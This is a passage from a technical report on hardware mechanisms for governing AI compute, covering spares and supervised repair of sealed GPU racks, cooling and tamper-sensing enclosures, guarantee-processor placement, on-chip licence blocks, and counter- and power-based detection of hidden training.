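An NVL72 has no room for 14 extra GPUs. Its owner could instead run 60 and hold 12 in reserve, again with about a 95% chance of lasting four years. *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks* (Patel and Nishball, 2025) puts the price of the rack at $3.1 million, so the reserve would tie up about $500,000. Running all 72 from the start and letting the number decline would be cheaper. The average loss over the four years would be about 6%, but the owner's software would have to cope with a falling number of working GPUs.

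Part of this reserve would replace spares that the operator needs anyway. Cui and colleagues estimate that large jobs need 5–20% extra capacity to cover failures, even when technicians can open every machine. Lablup's cluster had three spare servers for 60 in use. The spares were often unavailable because operators kept suspect machines out of the main job by assigning them other work.

Spare GPUs do not help when a shared part fails. In a GB200 rack, a failed CPU leaves two GPUs with no processor to send them work. If CPUs made up five of every eight permanent failures, as in the V100 cluster, nine failures would leave the owner with about 15 fewer usable GPUs. The *Beam Model Technical Report* traces most of its NVLink faults to the switches. CRN Asia's *Nvidia touts new storage platform, confidential computing for Vera Rubin NVL72* reports Nvidia's claim that the newer rack keeps running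 with some of its switch trays removed. If so, a sealed rack could keep running after a switch failed, though more slowly. The copper cables at the back of the rack may be harder to work around. In August 2025 Patel and Nishball found that the GB200's cables were still unreliable after extensive testing.

Early testing is still worthwhile, because a few machines cause much of the trouble. Three of the 63 servers in Lablup's cluster accounted for more than half of the times a server was left out of a large job. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions caused by calculation errors to seven servers. An owner who ran each rack for several weeks before sealing it could replace some of the weak parts while they were still easy to reach.

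### Why the network matters for spares

Spares work well in an NVL72 because every GPU connects to the same set of switches. *Characterizing the Scalability and Performance of Large-Scale AI Training Under Multi-Tenancy* (2026) reports that each GPU in the GB300 version has 18 NVLink ports, one for each switch chip. No GPU relays messages for another, so if one fails, the routes between the others stay the same, and a spare anywhere in the rack can take over its work at the same speed.

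Google connects its accelerators, called TPUs, in a three-dimensional grid. Each TPU has direct links to six neighbours and forwards traffic for others, so when one fails, the others lose a route through the network. Petrie and Aarne therefore think spares are simpler in switched racks than in grids.

Google has partly solved this problem. Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues (2026), in *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood*, explain that each rack holds a cube of 64 TPUs connected by fixed electrical cables, and that optical switches join the cubes together. The switches redirect light with tiny movable mirrors, so a job can use cubes from anywhere in the system. A full Ironwood system has 144 cubes, so it can run four large jobs of 32 cubes each and keep 16 cubes as spares.

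The unit of replacement is therefore 64 chips instead of one, which is manageable while technicians can repair the failed cube. If a system of 9,216 TPUs were sealed without repairs, and its chips failed permanently as often as the GPUs in the example above, it would lose one chip about every 30 hours and run out of its 16 spare cubes in about three weeks. The working chips in the damaged cubes might still do smaller jobs, but the system could no longer run all four large ones.

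### Repair under supervision

Most owners will need some way to repair sealed hardware. At Lablup's failure rate, a site with 10,000 GPUs would need about 310 physical repairs a year, or six a week. Enclosure size hardly changes that number, but larger enclosures expose more working hardware during each repair. If the site seals whole racks, technicians will open each one more than twice a year on average, and about 90% of the GPUs will be exposed at least once in a year. That share falls to about 12% with sealed trays and 3% with single-chip enclosures.

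Trays are also easier to exchange. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* describes compute trays that plug into the rack as they slide in and whose only other connections are two coolant hoses. A technician could replace a sealed tray without opening it and leave the repair to a supervised workshop.

Repairs give a dishonest owner several ways to hide tampering. The owner could break a seal, alter the hardware and then report a fault to explain the damage. A replacement part could contain a hidden probe. The owner could also declare a working GPU dead and move it to a secret site. Petrie and Aarne call for maintenance protocols to prevent this kind of deception, but leave the details to future work. For sealed trays, a protocol could have six steps:

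1. The operator tries a restart, a reset and a reboot from outside the enclosure. If the fault remains, the operator sends the inspectors an error log signed by the guarantee processor, or reports that the processor no longer responds.
2. The operator erases the model data, and the inspectors suspend the tray's right to issue certificates.
3. An inspector examines and photographs the seal before anyone moves the tray, because the repair will destroy any evidence of earlier tampering.
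4. A technician fits a sealed spare tray from a stock that both sides have tested, and the inspector checks its serial number against a register.
5. The faulty tray goes to a workshop that both sides control. Technicians replace the broken part on camera, and the inspectors keep the old part so that the owner cannot reuse it.
6. The inspector fits a new seal. The guarantee processor creates new keys and attests to the hardware and software now inside, and the tray joins the stock of spares.

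The last step takes more work if the enclosure derives its key from its own wall, because the workshop then has to fit a new wall and register a new key.

Inspectors can also look for sites that report too many faults. Suppose the owner of the 10,000 GPUs invents 100 faults a year to gain access to 100 healthy trays, raising the total from about 310 to 410. Chance would rarely add more than 35, so inspectors who knew the true failure rate would notice the increase. But the published rates imply between about 150 and 410 repairs a year for a site of this size, even with the 14% share held fixed. To recognise 410 as suspicious, inspectors would need the site's own history or records from other sites with the same hardware.

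Testing the discarded parts is more direct. If 100 of 410 still work, a random sample of 11 has about a 95% chance of including at least one working part. Some faults come and go, and Lablup's operators repeatedly set aside servers that were merely slow, so a working part does not prove that the owner cheated. But if many of a site's discarded parts worked, inspectors would have good reason to examine its other trays.

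## Removing heat from a sealed accelerator

A sealed enclosure, whatever its size, has to release the heat produced inside it. Bank security modules hardly face this problem. *Anti-Tamper Radio* (Staat, Tobisch and colleagues, 2021) describes the IBM 4767, which is certified at the top FIPS 140 level, as a plug-in card protected by a conducting mesh and voltage and temperature sensors. A standard PCIe slot supplies such a card with at most 75 watts. An NVIDIA B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, according to Petrie and Aarne, so the cooling for a sealed tray of four must be able to remove at least 4,800 watts.

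The tray can't shed all its heat through its walls alone. A surface in still air loses roughly 10 watts per square metre for each degree it is warmer than the room. A tray 45 centimetres wide, 76 deep and 4.4 high has about 0.8 square metres of surface. At 40 °C above room temperature, it would lose about 320 watts, or 7% of the heat its GPUs produce.

Newer hardware will make sealed accelerators harder to cool. In March 2025 ServeTheHome reported that the cooling company CoolIT had shown a cold plate for 4 kilowatts of heat. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* (2026) cites a forecast of 600 kilowatts for NVIDIA's Rubin Ultra NVL576 rack in the second half of 2027, five times the load of a GB200 rack.

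Petrie and Aarne describe two places for the wall. It can go between the chip and the cold plate, which leaves the normal cooling system outside, or around both.

### A sensing layer between chip and cold plate

A wall under the cold plate has to carry all the chip's heat. The extra temperature it causes is

temperature rise = power × thickness ÷ (conductivity × area)

Conductivity measures how easily heat passes through a material, in watts per metre per degree (W/mK). Suppose that the B200's 1,200 watts spread evenly over 16 square centimetres, about the area of its two dies. A tamper sensor on a plain polymer film 50 micrometres thick, with a conductivity of 0.2 W/mK, would make the chip hotter by

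1,200 × 0.00005 ÷ (0.2 × 0.0016) ≈ 190 °C

No accelerator would survive that. The table repeats the sum for other materials, and for a 4-kilowatt chip of the same area.

| Layer | Thickness | Conductivity (W/mK) | Rise at 1,200 W | Rise at 4,000 W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain polymer | 50 µm | 0.2 | 190 °C | 625 °C |
| Polymer with heat-conducting filler | 50 µm | 2 | 19 °C | 63 °C |
| Silicon or a similar material | 100 µm | 150 | 0.5 °C | 1.7 °C |
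| Extra joint of thermal paste | 50 µm | 5 | 7.5 °C | 25 °C |

Whether a 19 °C rise is acceptable depends on the cooling system's margin. If coolant arrives at 40 °C and the chip must stay below 90 °C, 50 °C is available for the whole path between them, and the filled polymer takes up more than a third of it. The operator could compensate by supplying coolant 19 °C colder, but this uses energy. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* (2026) points out that operators save on cooling by using warmer water, but their chips run hotter. A sensing layer reduces the margin that makes warm water possible. Chips also have hot spots, and where the heat flow is twice the average, the temperature rise is also twice the average.

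A silicon sensing layer conducts heat so well that the layer itself adds little to the chip's temperature. Most of the increase comes from the extra joint, because a separate layer needs thermal paste on both sides, whereas the original design needed only one layer of paste. Without paste, even a 10-micrometre air gap would add nearly 290 °C. A silicon layer with one extra joint would add about 8 °C on a B200, which many systems could probably tolerate, and about 27 °C on a 4-kilowatt chip, which many could not. A chip maker could avoid the extra joint by bonding the sensor to the die during packaging, but every accelerator design would then need its own version of the sensor.

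### Bringing liquid through the wall

If the cold plate is inside the enclosure, the chip can keep its normal contact with it, but the coolant has to pass through the enclosure wall. The size of the opening depends on the coolant. *Energy-Aware Computing in the Year 2026* reports that liquids have up to four times the heat capacity of air. Water is also about 800 times denser than air, so a litre of it carries roughly 3,500 times as much heat. Removing 1,200 watts with coolant that warms by 10 °C takes 1.7 litres of water a minute, or about 6,000 litres of air.

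At one metre a second, the water for four GPUs fits through a pipe 12 millimetres wide, with another to bring it back. Both openings are small but wide enough for a probe. The pipe and cold plate offer some protection, because an attacker who gets a probe into the pipe still has to cut through metal to reach the chip. But this route leads to the back of the die, and Staat and colleagues cite researchers who got round a chip's tamper detection by probing it from the back.

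Petrie and Aarne suggest fitting the coolant pipe with a barrier that lets liquid through. It could be a metal plug with 150 curved channels, each a millimetre wide and two centimetres long. By a rough estimate, the plug would reduce the coolant pressure by about one kilopascal, and pumping the coolant through it would take a fraction of a watt. Cold plates already contain finer channels, so the filters that protect them should also keep the plug clear.

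Some liquid-cooled racks still release part of their heat into the air. If a 120-kilowatt rack released 15% of its heat this way, as Lenovo's version of the GB300 does, each of its 27 trays would release an average of 670 watts. To remove that heat, a sealed tray would need extra cold plates for its smaller components, or an internal fan that blew air over a liquid-cooled radiator.

An alternative is to keep the coolant inside as well. Petrie and Aarne describe a closed inner loop that gives its heat to the data centre's water through a heat exchanger, a stack of thin plates with one liquid on each side. No pipe then leads from the outside to the cold plate. The exchanger can also have a much larger area than the chip. Twenty plates of 25 by 10 centimetres provide half a square metre, and spread over that area, the same plain polymer film that would add 190 °C at the chip adds

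4,800 × 0.00005 ÷ (0.2 × 0.5) ≈ 2.4 °C

for all four GPUs together. A tamper sensor could therefore cover the exchanger without overheating anything, although someone would have to build it into every plate. The two liquids would add several degrees more, as in any heat exchanger.

The main drawback is maintenance, because the inner loop needs its own pump, which technicians could not replace without opening the seal. A leak would also go on for longer before anyone could stop it, though a coolant that doesn't conduct electricity would reduce the damage. HotHardware's *ASRock's Liquid-Cooled NVIDIA HGX B300 Server Doesn't Use Any Water* describes a server that uses such a fluid and is sold as a complete factory-built system. Filling the whole enclosure with a non-conducting fluid would cool the smaller components too, but technicians would have to drain it before every repair.

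### Letting air through

Air cooling needs far larger openings. Cooling a single B200 with air moving at five metres a second takes an opening of 200 square centimetres, the entire front of a tray 4.4 centimetres high. Air-cooled trays are taller for this reason, so they would have even more open area to protect.

Petrie and Aarne propose filling the opening with metallised foam. Air can pass through the pores, but they leave no straight path for a tool, and radio sensors inside could detect changes to the foam's shape. The foam also resists airflow. If it added 200 pascals of pressure and the fans were 50% efficient, each GPU would need 40 watts of extra fan power, or 3% of the GPU's own power use. Denser or dust-clogged foam would need more fan power.

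Some secure facilities already have to let air through a wall that keeps radio waves in. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for protecting AI companies against the most capable states, would require shielded racks for systems that process the most sensitive models. The shielding must weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion, at frequencies from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Narrow metal tubes can do this and still admit air, because a tube weakens waves much longer than its width by roughly 32 decibels over every length equal to its diameter. A honeycomb of tubes 5 millimetres wide and 16 long would be enough. Probes could still pass through the straight holes, so a sensor behind the honeycomb would have to detect them.

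Petrie and Aarne sketch all these layouts but report no thermal tests. For new racks, coolant pipes through the enclosure wall look best, since they need only small holes and almost no extra power, and leave the chip's own cooling unchanged. If the enclosure only has to show an inspector that someone tampered with it, seals on the lid and the coolant fittings could complete the design. An enclosure that reacts to tampering also needs sensors that work close to heat and moving fluid.

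### Conductive meshes

The usual sensor is a battery-backed mesh of conducting tracks in the wall. Staat and colleagues report that an analysis of an older IBM module, the 4758, found good protection against physical attack. They add that IBM's modules require several intricate manufacturing steps and intensive quality control. Other products have been less secure. Researchers have used needles to bypass the protection of two payment terminals and read card details and PINs.

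Air and liquid coolants don't disturb a mesh, but every vent or pipe leaves a gap in it. Vibration is a risk because the tracks can be brittle. Heat also raises the resistance of copper tracks by about 0.4% per degree Celsius, so a mesh that warms by 40 °C when a training run starts will read 16% higher. A cut track would still be obvious because current would stop flowing. But if an attacker first connects a wire around the section to be cut, the resistance changes much less, and the change could fall within the range that the circuit has to ignore to allow for heat.

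Security modules also treat extreme temperatures as attacks. *The Wiretap Channel for Capacitive PUF-Based Security Enclosures* (Garb, Xhemrishi and colleagues, 2022) cites an HP module that raises a tamper alarm below −20 °C or above 100 °C. An accelerator could exceed the upper limit by accident if its coolant stopped flowing. At full load, 1,200 watts would heat a half-kilogram copper cold plate by about 6 °C a second, taking it from 50 °C to 100 °C in eight seconds. The chip would have to cut its own power before then, or a pump failure would trigger the alarm and erase its keys. Petrie and Aarne suggest also sensing how fast the temperature changes, but in an AI server the alarm would have to tolerate the sudden changes that normal work causes.

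### Covers that produce their own key

Garb and colleagues study a battery-free cover that works as a physically unclonable function, or PUF. The cover has two layers of copper electrodes, each 0.1 millimetres wide, separated by a plastic called polyimide. Small manufacturing differences give each cover its own pattern of capacitance, the ability to store electric charge. A circuit takes 128 readings of this pattern in about 50 milliseconds and turns them into the key. O'Gara and colleagues note that such an enclosure protects a device while it is switched off and can check for tampering once it is running.

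A drill 0.3 millimetres wide destroys at least two of the cover's electrodes and changes the readings. Temperature also changes the readings, but the device must produce exactly the same key every time. The circuit therefore has to correct changes caused by heat without also correcting those caused by a drill. The researchers compared the two effects using measurements from 115 covers and tests between −20 °C and 60 °C. Warming from 0 °C to 60 °C widened the spread of readings by 207 in the circuit's units, and drilling widened it by 787. The researchers then designed an error-correcting code that uses this difference. In simulation, an attacker who had drilled a hole still faced about as much work as guessing a 100-bit key.

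The temperature results are encouraging for an AI server, at least up to 60 °C, but the analysis doesn't address vibration. The cover is about 0.3 millimetres thick. Even if only a sixth of that were polyimide, placing the cover between a B200 and its cold plate would add 190 °C to the temperature difference between them. The cover could go on the outer wall of a tray instead, but it would need openings for pipes and a much larger area. The version that wraps round a whole device measures 18.5 by 9 centimetres, and a tray would need about 47 times that area.

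A second thermal problem is that a resin filling traps heat. Lasers can drill holes a few hundredths of a millimetre wide, too small for the cover to detect reliably, so Garb and colleagues rely partly on a thick casing and resin to keep probes away from the circuit. Resin suits a module that produces little heat, but in an AI tray, a component giving off 10 watts over 10 square centimetres would run 250 °C hotter under 5 millimetres of ordinary resin if the heat had no other way out.

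### Radio inside the case

Staat and colleagues put antennas inside a metal case instead of sensors in its walls. One antenna sends a signal, which reflects off everything in the case before it reaches the other. A monitor compares the received pattern with one recorded when the case was known to be intact. A needle pushed through the wall changes the reflections.

To measure this, the researchers had a robot lower needles through holes in the lid. In an empty aluminium box, the system detected a needle 0.1 millimetres thick once it was 16 millimetres inside. They then repeated the test on a working server with its fans on, switching the processors between idle and full load about every three hours for ten days. Processor temperatures varied by more than 20 °C. After the software discarded the 30% of frequencies that fluctuated most in normal use, laboratory equipment detected a 1-millimetre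 needle at 114 to 116 of 117 positions. Radio chips costing under $5 each detected it at 90 to 108.

The system produced no false alarms in these figures because the researchers set the threshold just high enough to exclude every normal reading, so the result doesn't predict how many false alarms an operator would see in four years. They limited the test to 117 of the 170 positions that a needle could reach, mostly because the antennas covered the others poorly. More antennas could help there. All the needles were metal, and the researchers warn that a plastic one carrying a very thin wire might be harder to detect.

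This method works with small air holes in the lid. The holes were 2.5 millimetres wide, too small to affect radio waves 3 to 14 centimetres long. Cooling one B200 with air moving at five metres a second would take about 4,000 such holes.

Fans are more troublesome because their moving blades keep changing the radio reflections. Shaygan Tabar, Elders-Boll and colleagues tested a desktop computer in *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025), using 20 megahertz of bandwidth instead of 7 gigahertz to avoid interfering with other radio users. When they set the alarm threshold with the fan off, turning the fan on made 83% of normal readings look like tampering. Raising the threshold to allow for the fan made the system miss 77% of needles.

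To reduce the fan's effect on the signal, the researchers put a panel of 64 small reflectors inside the case. After software adjusted the reflectors so that the fan had little effect, the system missed 23% of needles with no false alarms. The panel also helps against an attacker who transmits a signal to cancel the needle's effect, because the attacker can't know how the reflectors are set. Still, a 23% miss rate is poor for an enclosure that has to stop a single determined attempt. The wider frequency range worked better in the earlier server test, and a shielded rack might make that range acceptable by keeping the signal inside.

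A liquid-cooled tray without fans would remove the largest source of disturbance. Metal pipes should also keep the moving coolant from affecting the radio signal, although neither study tested this. The height of the tray could be a more serious problem. Staat and colleagues, whose server was 9 centimetres high, note that radio sensing works badly within a quarter of a wavelength of a wall. In a tray 4.4 centimetres high, every point is that close to the top or bottom at frequencies below about 3.4 gigahertz, so only part of the 2–9 gigahertz range would be useful. *AI Surge Accelerates the Transition to Liquid Cooling* cites a cooling product for AI servers half as high as this tray, where the limit would be about 6.8 gigahertz. Sensing would work even less well at the circuit board, because it lies near the bottom.

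Detection has to be fast if the response is to stop an attack. One radio measurement took 250 milliseconds with the laboratory equipment and 700 with the cheap chips. The prototype averaged ten measurements, so a full reading took between 2.5 and 7 seconds, though the researchers had not tried to make it fast. A mesh can react within milliseconds, so a designer might use radio to monitor the inside of a large enclosure and a mesh to protect the parts that hold the keys.

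### A mesh that rotates

Staat and colleagues also mention a security module by Götte and Scheuermann that is hard for an attacker to reach because it rotates constantly at more than 500 turns a minute. In this kind of module, called an inertial module, a mesh spins around the protected electronics, and motion sensors detect any attempt to stop it. At 500 turns a minute, each track in the mesh passes the same point every 120 milliseconds. The track would hit any probe that stayed there longer, so the mesh can have gaps wide enough for air to flow through.

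A spinning mesh handles heat well but fits badly into a rack. A mesh spinning around the long axis of a 45-centimetre-wide tray would need to be more than 45 centimetres high, taking up as much height as ten trays. Pipes and cables could enter only along the axis, and the bearings would wear. The design seems better suited to a small separate box that stores keys than to the accelerators.

The table compares the four methods. "Tested" refers to the experiments above, and the other entries follow from how each method works.

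| Method | Airflow | Liquid cooling | Vibration | Temperature swings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conductive mesh | Vents leave gaps | Pipes leave gaps | Tracks may crack | Readings drift, but a cut is obvious |
| Capacitive PUF cover | Vents leave gaps | Pipes leave gaps | Unknown | Tested from −20 °C to 60 °C |
| Anti-tamper radio | Small holes are harmless; tested with fans, which can cause false alarms or missed needles | Metal pipes should be harmless | Tested only in a stationary server | Tested with swings of over 20 °C in the processor |
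| Rotating mesh | Air passes through | Pipes must enter along the axis | The mesh itself vibrates | Probably little effect |

The radio system has also not yet been shown to cope with transport. Staat and colleagues point out that a device initialised at the factory would be exposed to colder and hotter conditions, humidity, vibration and knocks on the way to its owner. If the system ran checks throughout the journey, these conditions might set off an alarm before anyone had switched on the server. Initialising it in the data centre would avoid this, but the hardware would then need other protection during shipping.

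### Sealed servers and AI enclosures

At least one company has sealed a device larger than a plug-in card. HashiCorp, whose software works with the ENFORCER SRX1 from Private Machines, lists it as the first server certified at level 4 of FIPS 140-2. This is evidence that strong tamper response can work at the scale of a server. But HashiCorp describes the SRX1 as a machine for secure cloud computing and for protecting keys, so this doesn't show that the same enclosure could remove the heat from several kilowatts of accelerators.

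In a recruitment notice on the forum LessWrong, jonathan h writes that the firm TamperSec develops physical enclosures specifically for AI hardware, to stop attackers from extracting model weights or disabling governance mechanisms on the chip. The firm wanted to hire engineers to design sensor layers and conductive tracks, which suggests a form of mesh. He also claims that the product prevents nanometre-scale modifications, but the source is a job advertisement, not a test report.

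Another team, listed in the PL Network directory, is designing open, tamper-proof computing hardware, such as GPUs, that could disable itself if someone broke the rules. It says it has demonstrated prototypes at the AI Security Forum and elsewhere, and has raised philanthropic funding. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall and colleagues, 2025) includes anti-tamper hardware among the field's unsolved problems.

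To show that the enclosure suits an AI data centre, a developer would have to do more than demonstrate that its sensor detects a drill. The developer would also have to run it for months around accelerators at full power, with jobs starting and stopping, and publish the chip temperatures and the number of false alarms. The closest published test described here is the ten-day experiment with the running server, which had two processors and no AI accelerators.

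## Finding chip area, board space and power for the added parts

A sealed server also needs room for the parts that monitor its use and respond to tampering. They are small compared with a GPU, but they need space in the most crowded places in the rack: the accelerator die, the package around it and a tray only 4.4 centimetres high. Where the guarantee processor is placed also determines what it can monitor and how easily the owner can deceive it.

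### Five places for the guarantee processor

Petrie and Aarne prefer to place a processor designed by a third party at the NIC, which lies on the data path between servers. The table compares five other places they discuss. They give no board area or wattage for any of the five, so the entries on space are rough.

| Place | What it can observe | How hard its inputs are to falsify | Space | Whose help it needs |
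|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator die | Almost everything on the chip | Very hard | Probably under 1% of the die | Accelerator designer |
| Chiplet in the package | Whatever the designer connects to it | Hard | Scarce room beside the dies | Accelerator designer |
| HBM | Weights and other stored data | Hard | Part of the memory stack | Memory maker and accelerator designer |
| Server management module | Power and physical state of the tray, perhaps memory | Fairly easy | Replaces an existing module | Server maker or operator |
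| PCIe slot | Parts of the GPU's memory | Moderately hard | One drive slot | Operator, and NVIDIA for memory access |

The die may not need any new circuits. Each NVIDIA GPU reportedly contains 10 to 40 small management processors, some with full access to the chip, including its memory controllers. New firmware could have them check workloads. However, NVIDIA would have to write or approve that firmware, and a processor with a secret design would be hard for outsiders to audit. An owner might also get the chip to accept altered firmware by disturbing its voltage while it checks the firmware's signature. A dedicated block with a published design would be easier to audit. It would also be made with the rest of the die, so nobody could divert chips before it was added.

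A chiplet is a separate small die inside the same package. One chiplet design could serve several accelerators, but it would take up scarce space close to the main dies, where memory also needs to be because moving it further away slows access. The designer also has to stop an owner from replacing the chiplet with a fake that appears compliant. O'Gara and colleagues suggest pairing, in which components compare identifiers and work only with the parts they were paired with.

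A processor inside the HBM could take snapshots of a model's weights and recheck some of the calculations. Every leading accelerator uses HBM, so the design would transfer well between them. In April 2025, however, HBM had little or no reprogrammable computing ability, although Samsung and SK Hynix were trying to add it.

The server management module, which holds the baseboard management controller, is the easiest part to replace. A new version would take up no extra space if the added circuits fitted on the same card. But the module is not on the main data path, so an owner could more easily feed it false readings.

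Operators may not use all eight drive slots in an NVL72 tray, so a PCIe card could go into one of them. NVIDIA lets other companies' devices read a GPU's memory directly, but the data pass through several components on the way, and a sophisticated owner might alter them there. The early version of NVIDIA's confidential computing also blocked such access, so it would have to make an exception for the card.

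The card cannot take a consistent snapshot of the GPU's memory while the GPU is running, because its connection is too slow. A drive slot carries about 16 gigabytes a second, so copying the 192 gigabytes of a B200's memory takes 12 seconds, while the GPU can rewrite all of it in about 25 milliseconds. The GPU would have to pause during the copy, and one 12-second pause an hour would take up 0.3% of its working time.

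### How large a processor it takes

Petrie and Aarne would like the guarantee processor to be able to recheck the work of one streaming multiprocessor, the basic compute unit repeated across a GPU. They count 192 of these on a Blackwell chip, so the processor would need about 1/192 (0.5%) of the chip's computing power. If it were as efficient as the GPU, it would have about 1.1 billion transistors (208 billion ÷ 192) and draw about 6 watts (1,200 ÷ 192). That comes to 25 watts for a tray of four GPUs and 450 watts for a rack, or 0.4% of the rack's 120 kilowatts.

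In practice the processor would probably be less efficient. Petrie and Aarne suggest using FPGAs, chips with reconfigurable circuits, because auditors can inspect the configuration and the regular layout makes physical changes easier to spot. If an FPGA needed ten times as much energy for the same arithmetic, a tray would need 250 watts, but a drive slot supplies only roughly 25.

A smaller processor would still be useful, because it needs to check only a random sample of the results. If an owner falsified one result in 1,000, then 3,000 random checks would have a 95% chance of catching at least one false result. A processor half the size would take twice as long to make those checks, so a designer can save power by accepting slower detection.

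The processor also has to store its records. Petrie and Aarne estimate that a log of each accelerator's operations would grow by about 10 kilobytes a second, or 78 gigabytes in 90 days. The log won't fit on the processor's own die, so it needs a separate flash memory chip on the board. The processor also needs a small secure memory to detect whether anyone has altered the flash.

An unrelated design supports the view that memory and arithmetic take up more room than the circuits that enforce security rules. *Trusted Hardware Acceleration for Malicious-Secure Function Secret Sharing* (2026) describes a module for private computation that would occupy 0.384 square millimetres, or 0.046% of the die of NVIDIA's older A100. The circuits that enforce its security policy make up only 6% of the added area, while an arithmetic unit takes up 61% and a 256-kilobyte memory 23%.

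### Thousands of blocks on one die

A single guarantee processor is a single target. Petrie (2025), in *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute*, proposes spreading thousands of small security blocks across the die instead. Each block controls some simple but essential function, such as routing data left or right, and works as follows:

1. When the chip powers on, the block's usage allowance is zero and its part of the chip does nothing.
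2. The block generates a random number and sends it to the authority, usually through the owner.
3. The authority signs a licence for that number.
4. The block checks the signature and increases its allowance.
5. Each operation reduces the allowance by one. At zero, the block stops its part of the chip.

The signature circuit needs about 9,000 logic gates, or 36,000 transistors, and Petrie allows 40,000 for the whole block. The total for 10,000 blocks is

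10,000 × 40,000 = 0.4 billion transistors

which is 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100. On a Rubin GPU, with 336 billion, it would be 0.12%. Power should be a minor cost too. If the blocks were as busy as the rest of a 700-watt H100, they would use 3.5 watts, but they rarely have a signature to check.

To unlock the chip, an attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the functions they control. The blocks are less useful for monitoring, since they limit how much the chip can run but can't tell training from other work. Ansari also notes that the blocks are exposed across the chip's surface, with no tamper-proof boundary around them. A guarantee processor in an enclosure is easier to protect, but one successful attack defeats it. Ansari says all types of on-chip metering still need research and development.

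Licensing every block separately creates work for the authority. Each chip would need 10,000 new licences even after an ordinary restart following a fault, and a fleet of 100,000 accelerators would need a billion after a power cut. A bank security module that produces 10,000 signatures a second would take 28 hours to sign them. A hundred modules could do it in 17 minutes, if the network to the authority were working.

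### What transistor counts leave out

The 0.5% figure covers only the blocks themselves, not the wiring needed to collect 10,000 random numbers and return 10,000 licences. The blocks also add delay, and a late signal can force the whole chip to run more slowly. Petrie therefore suggests putting them where the added delay would not slow the chip, which limits the functions a designer can choose to control.

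Factories test a chip through special connections that can read and set its internal state. An owner who could use the same connections might raise the allowance, so the manufacturer would have to close them permanently after testing. This would make later faults harder to diagnose.

Someone must also check that the protection has no gaps. Petrie calls for an audit of the layout to confirm that every route for data or calculation passes through several blocks. Inspectors would then take apart a sample of finished chips and compare them with the design. O'Gara and colleagues note that hidden changes get harder to find as chips become more complex, and every new accelerator would need its own audit.

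Reduced yield, meaning a smaller share of chips that work, may be the largest of these hidden costs. The extra area alone would lower yield only slightly. 0.5% of an H100 is about 4 square millimetres, and at one defect per ten square centimetres it would spoil about 0.4% of the chips. The greater difficulty is that security blocks may not suit the usual way of rescuing imperfect chips, which is to switch off the broken parts. NVIDIA, for example, sells the H100 with 132 of its 144 compute units switched on. If a manufacturer could bypass a broken security block in the same way, an attacker might be able to bypass a working one. Blocks can also fail later. If each chip had 10,000 essential blocks and one block in a million failed each year, about 1% of chips would lose an essential function annually.

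### Using the counters already on the chip

Accelerators already have performance counters, which record arithmetic operations, memory accesses and data sent to other chips. Reusing them would take no extra area, but engineers designed them for debugging, and O'Gara and colleagues warn that users can control and reset them. A governance version would have to block this control and keep its total when the power goes off. Flash memory is too slow, and wears out too quickly, to record every change, so the chip could save the total once an hour. A capacitor could power one last save if the supply failed.

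Reading detailed counters can greatly slow a job. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, cite a monitoring method that adds 1,200–5,300% to running time, making a job take 13 to 54 times as long. They instead took nine basic readings once a second, including power, temperature and memory use, which NVIDIA GPUs provide all the time. In tests on nine GPU models, their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy and did not measurably slow the GPU. It was less reliable when someone disguised training in a new way.

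Those results depend on the readings being genuine. An owner who controls the software could invent readings or replay ones recorded during permitted work. Rahman and Tajdari list three hardware protections that would prevent this: a tamper-resistant path for reading the counters, a signed channel that rejects old recordings, and a check that nobody has replaced the monitoring software. All three need the chip designer's help. Ansari considers adapted counters the cheapest form of metering and the weakest against a determined adversary, and would use them first for domestic regulation, where cloud providers cooperate.

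### Measuring the power supply

Power readings are harder to fake from software because they can be taken without relying on the chip. Petrie and Aarne mention a flexHEG prototype that makes high-resolution power measurements from outside the accelerator, but give no results. The closest published test is in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026). Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the supply cable of one H200 and recorded 930 five-second samples, covering 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work. Their software distinguished training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy on models it had not seen. It also recognised most attempts at disguise, though one kind was harder to detect until they added a special rule.

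The sensor can be fairly simple. Gargiulo and Kulp sampled the current 10 million times a second, but accuracy hardly changed when they kept only one reading in 256, or about 39,000 a second. Existing management controllers are slower still. *HPC HW Power Monitoring* describes a system in Bull supercomputers that measures a whole server blade 1,000 times a second, and individual voltage regulators 100 times a second, without slowing users' programs. These studies did not test whether that would be fast enough to classify AI work from power alone.

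Finding a place for the power probe is harder. Plug-in GPUs usually draw power from both a cable and the slot, so Leiden University's Accelerated Computing research group had to modify the connecting cards in its cluster to measure the total. A probe on a GB200 board's main supply would record the combined power of both GPUs and the CPU. The probe also needs protection. Gargiulo and Kulp expect an inspector to need physical access, tamper-resistant readout and probably continuous on-site monitoring.

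*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) tested a different check on the same type of GPU. The software learned only from a recording of permitted work and raised an alarm at anything else. It detected all 188 periods of training hidden among permitted work, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. But the check depends on the recording including all permitted work and nothing else. When the recording left out idle time, the alarm was on for nearly all idle time. If the owner secretly ran training during the recording, the software could later miss training.

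Power measurements are much weaker evidence of how many operations a chip has performed, which is what a cap on training requires. The meter shows only the total

energy = energy per operation × number of operations + overhead

and the energy per operation depends on the number format, the data and the chip's voltage. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, calculated how much hidden work a perfect meter could fail to rule out on an A100. The worst-case answer was 116% of the machine's capacity in the declared number format. (It can exceed 100% because hidden work may use a faster format.) With the strictest additional checks, such as rerunning the declared work under observed conditions, the limit fell to 5.9%. A power probe is therefore best as a cross-check on a counter or guarantee processor.

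### Battery, capacitors and antifuses

O'Gara and colleagues suggest putting the battery for the tamper sensors inside the enclosure, to cover reboots, shipping and storage. For a sensor circuit that draws 0.1 milliamperes, four years without mains power would take

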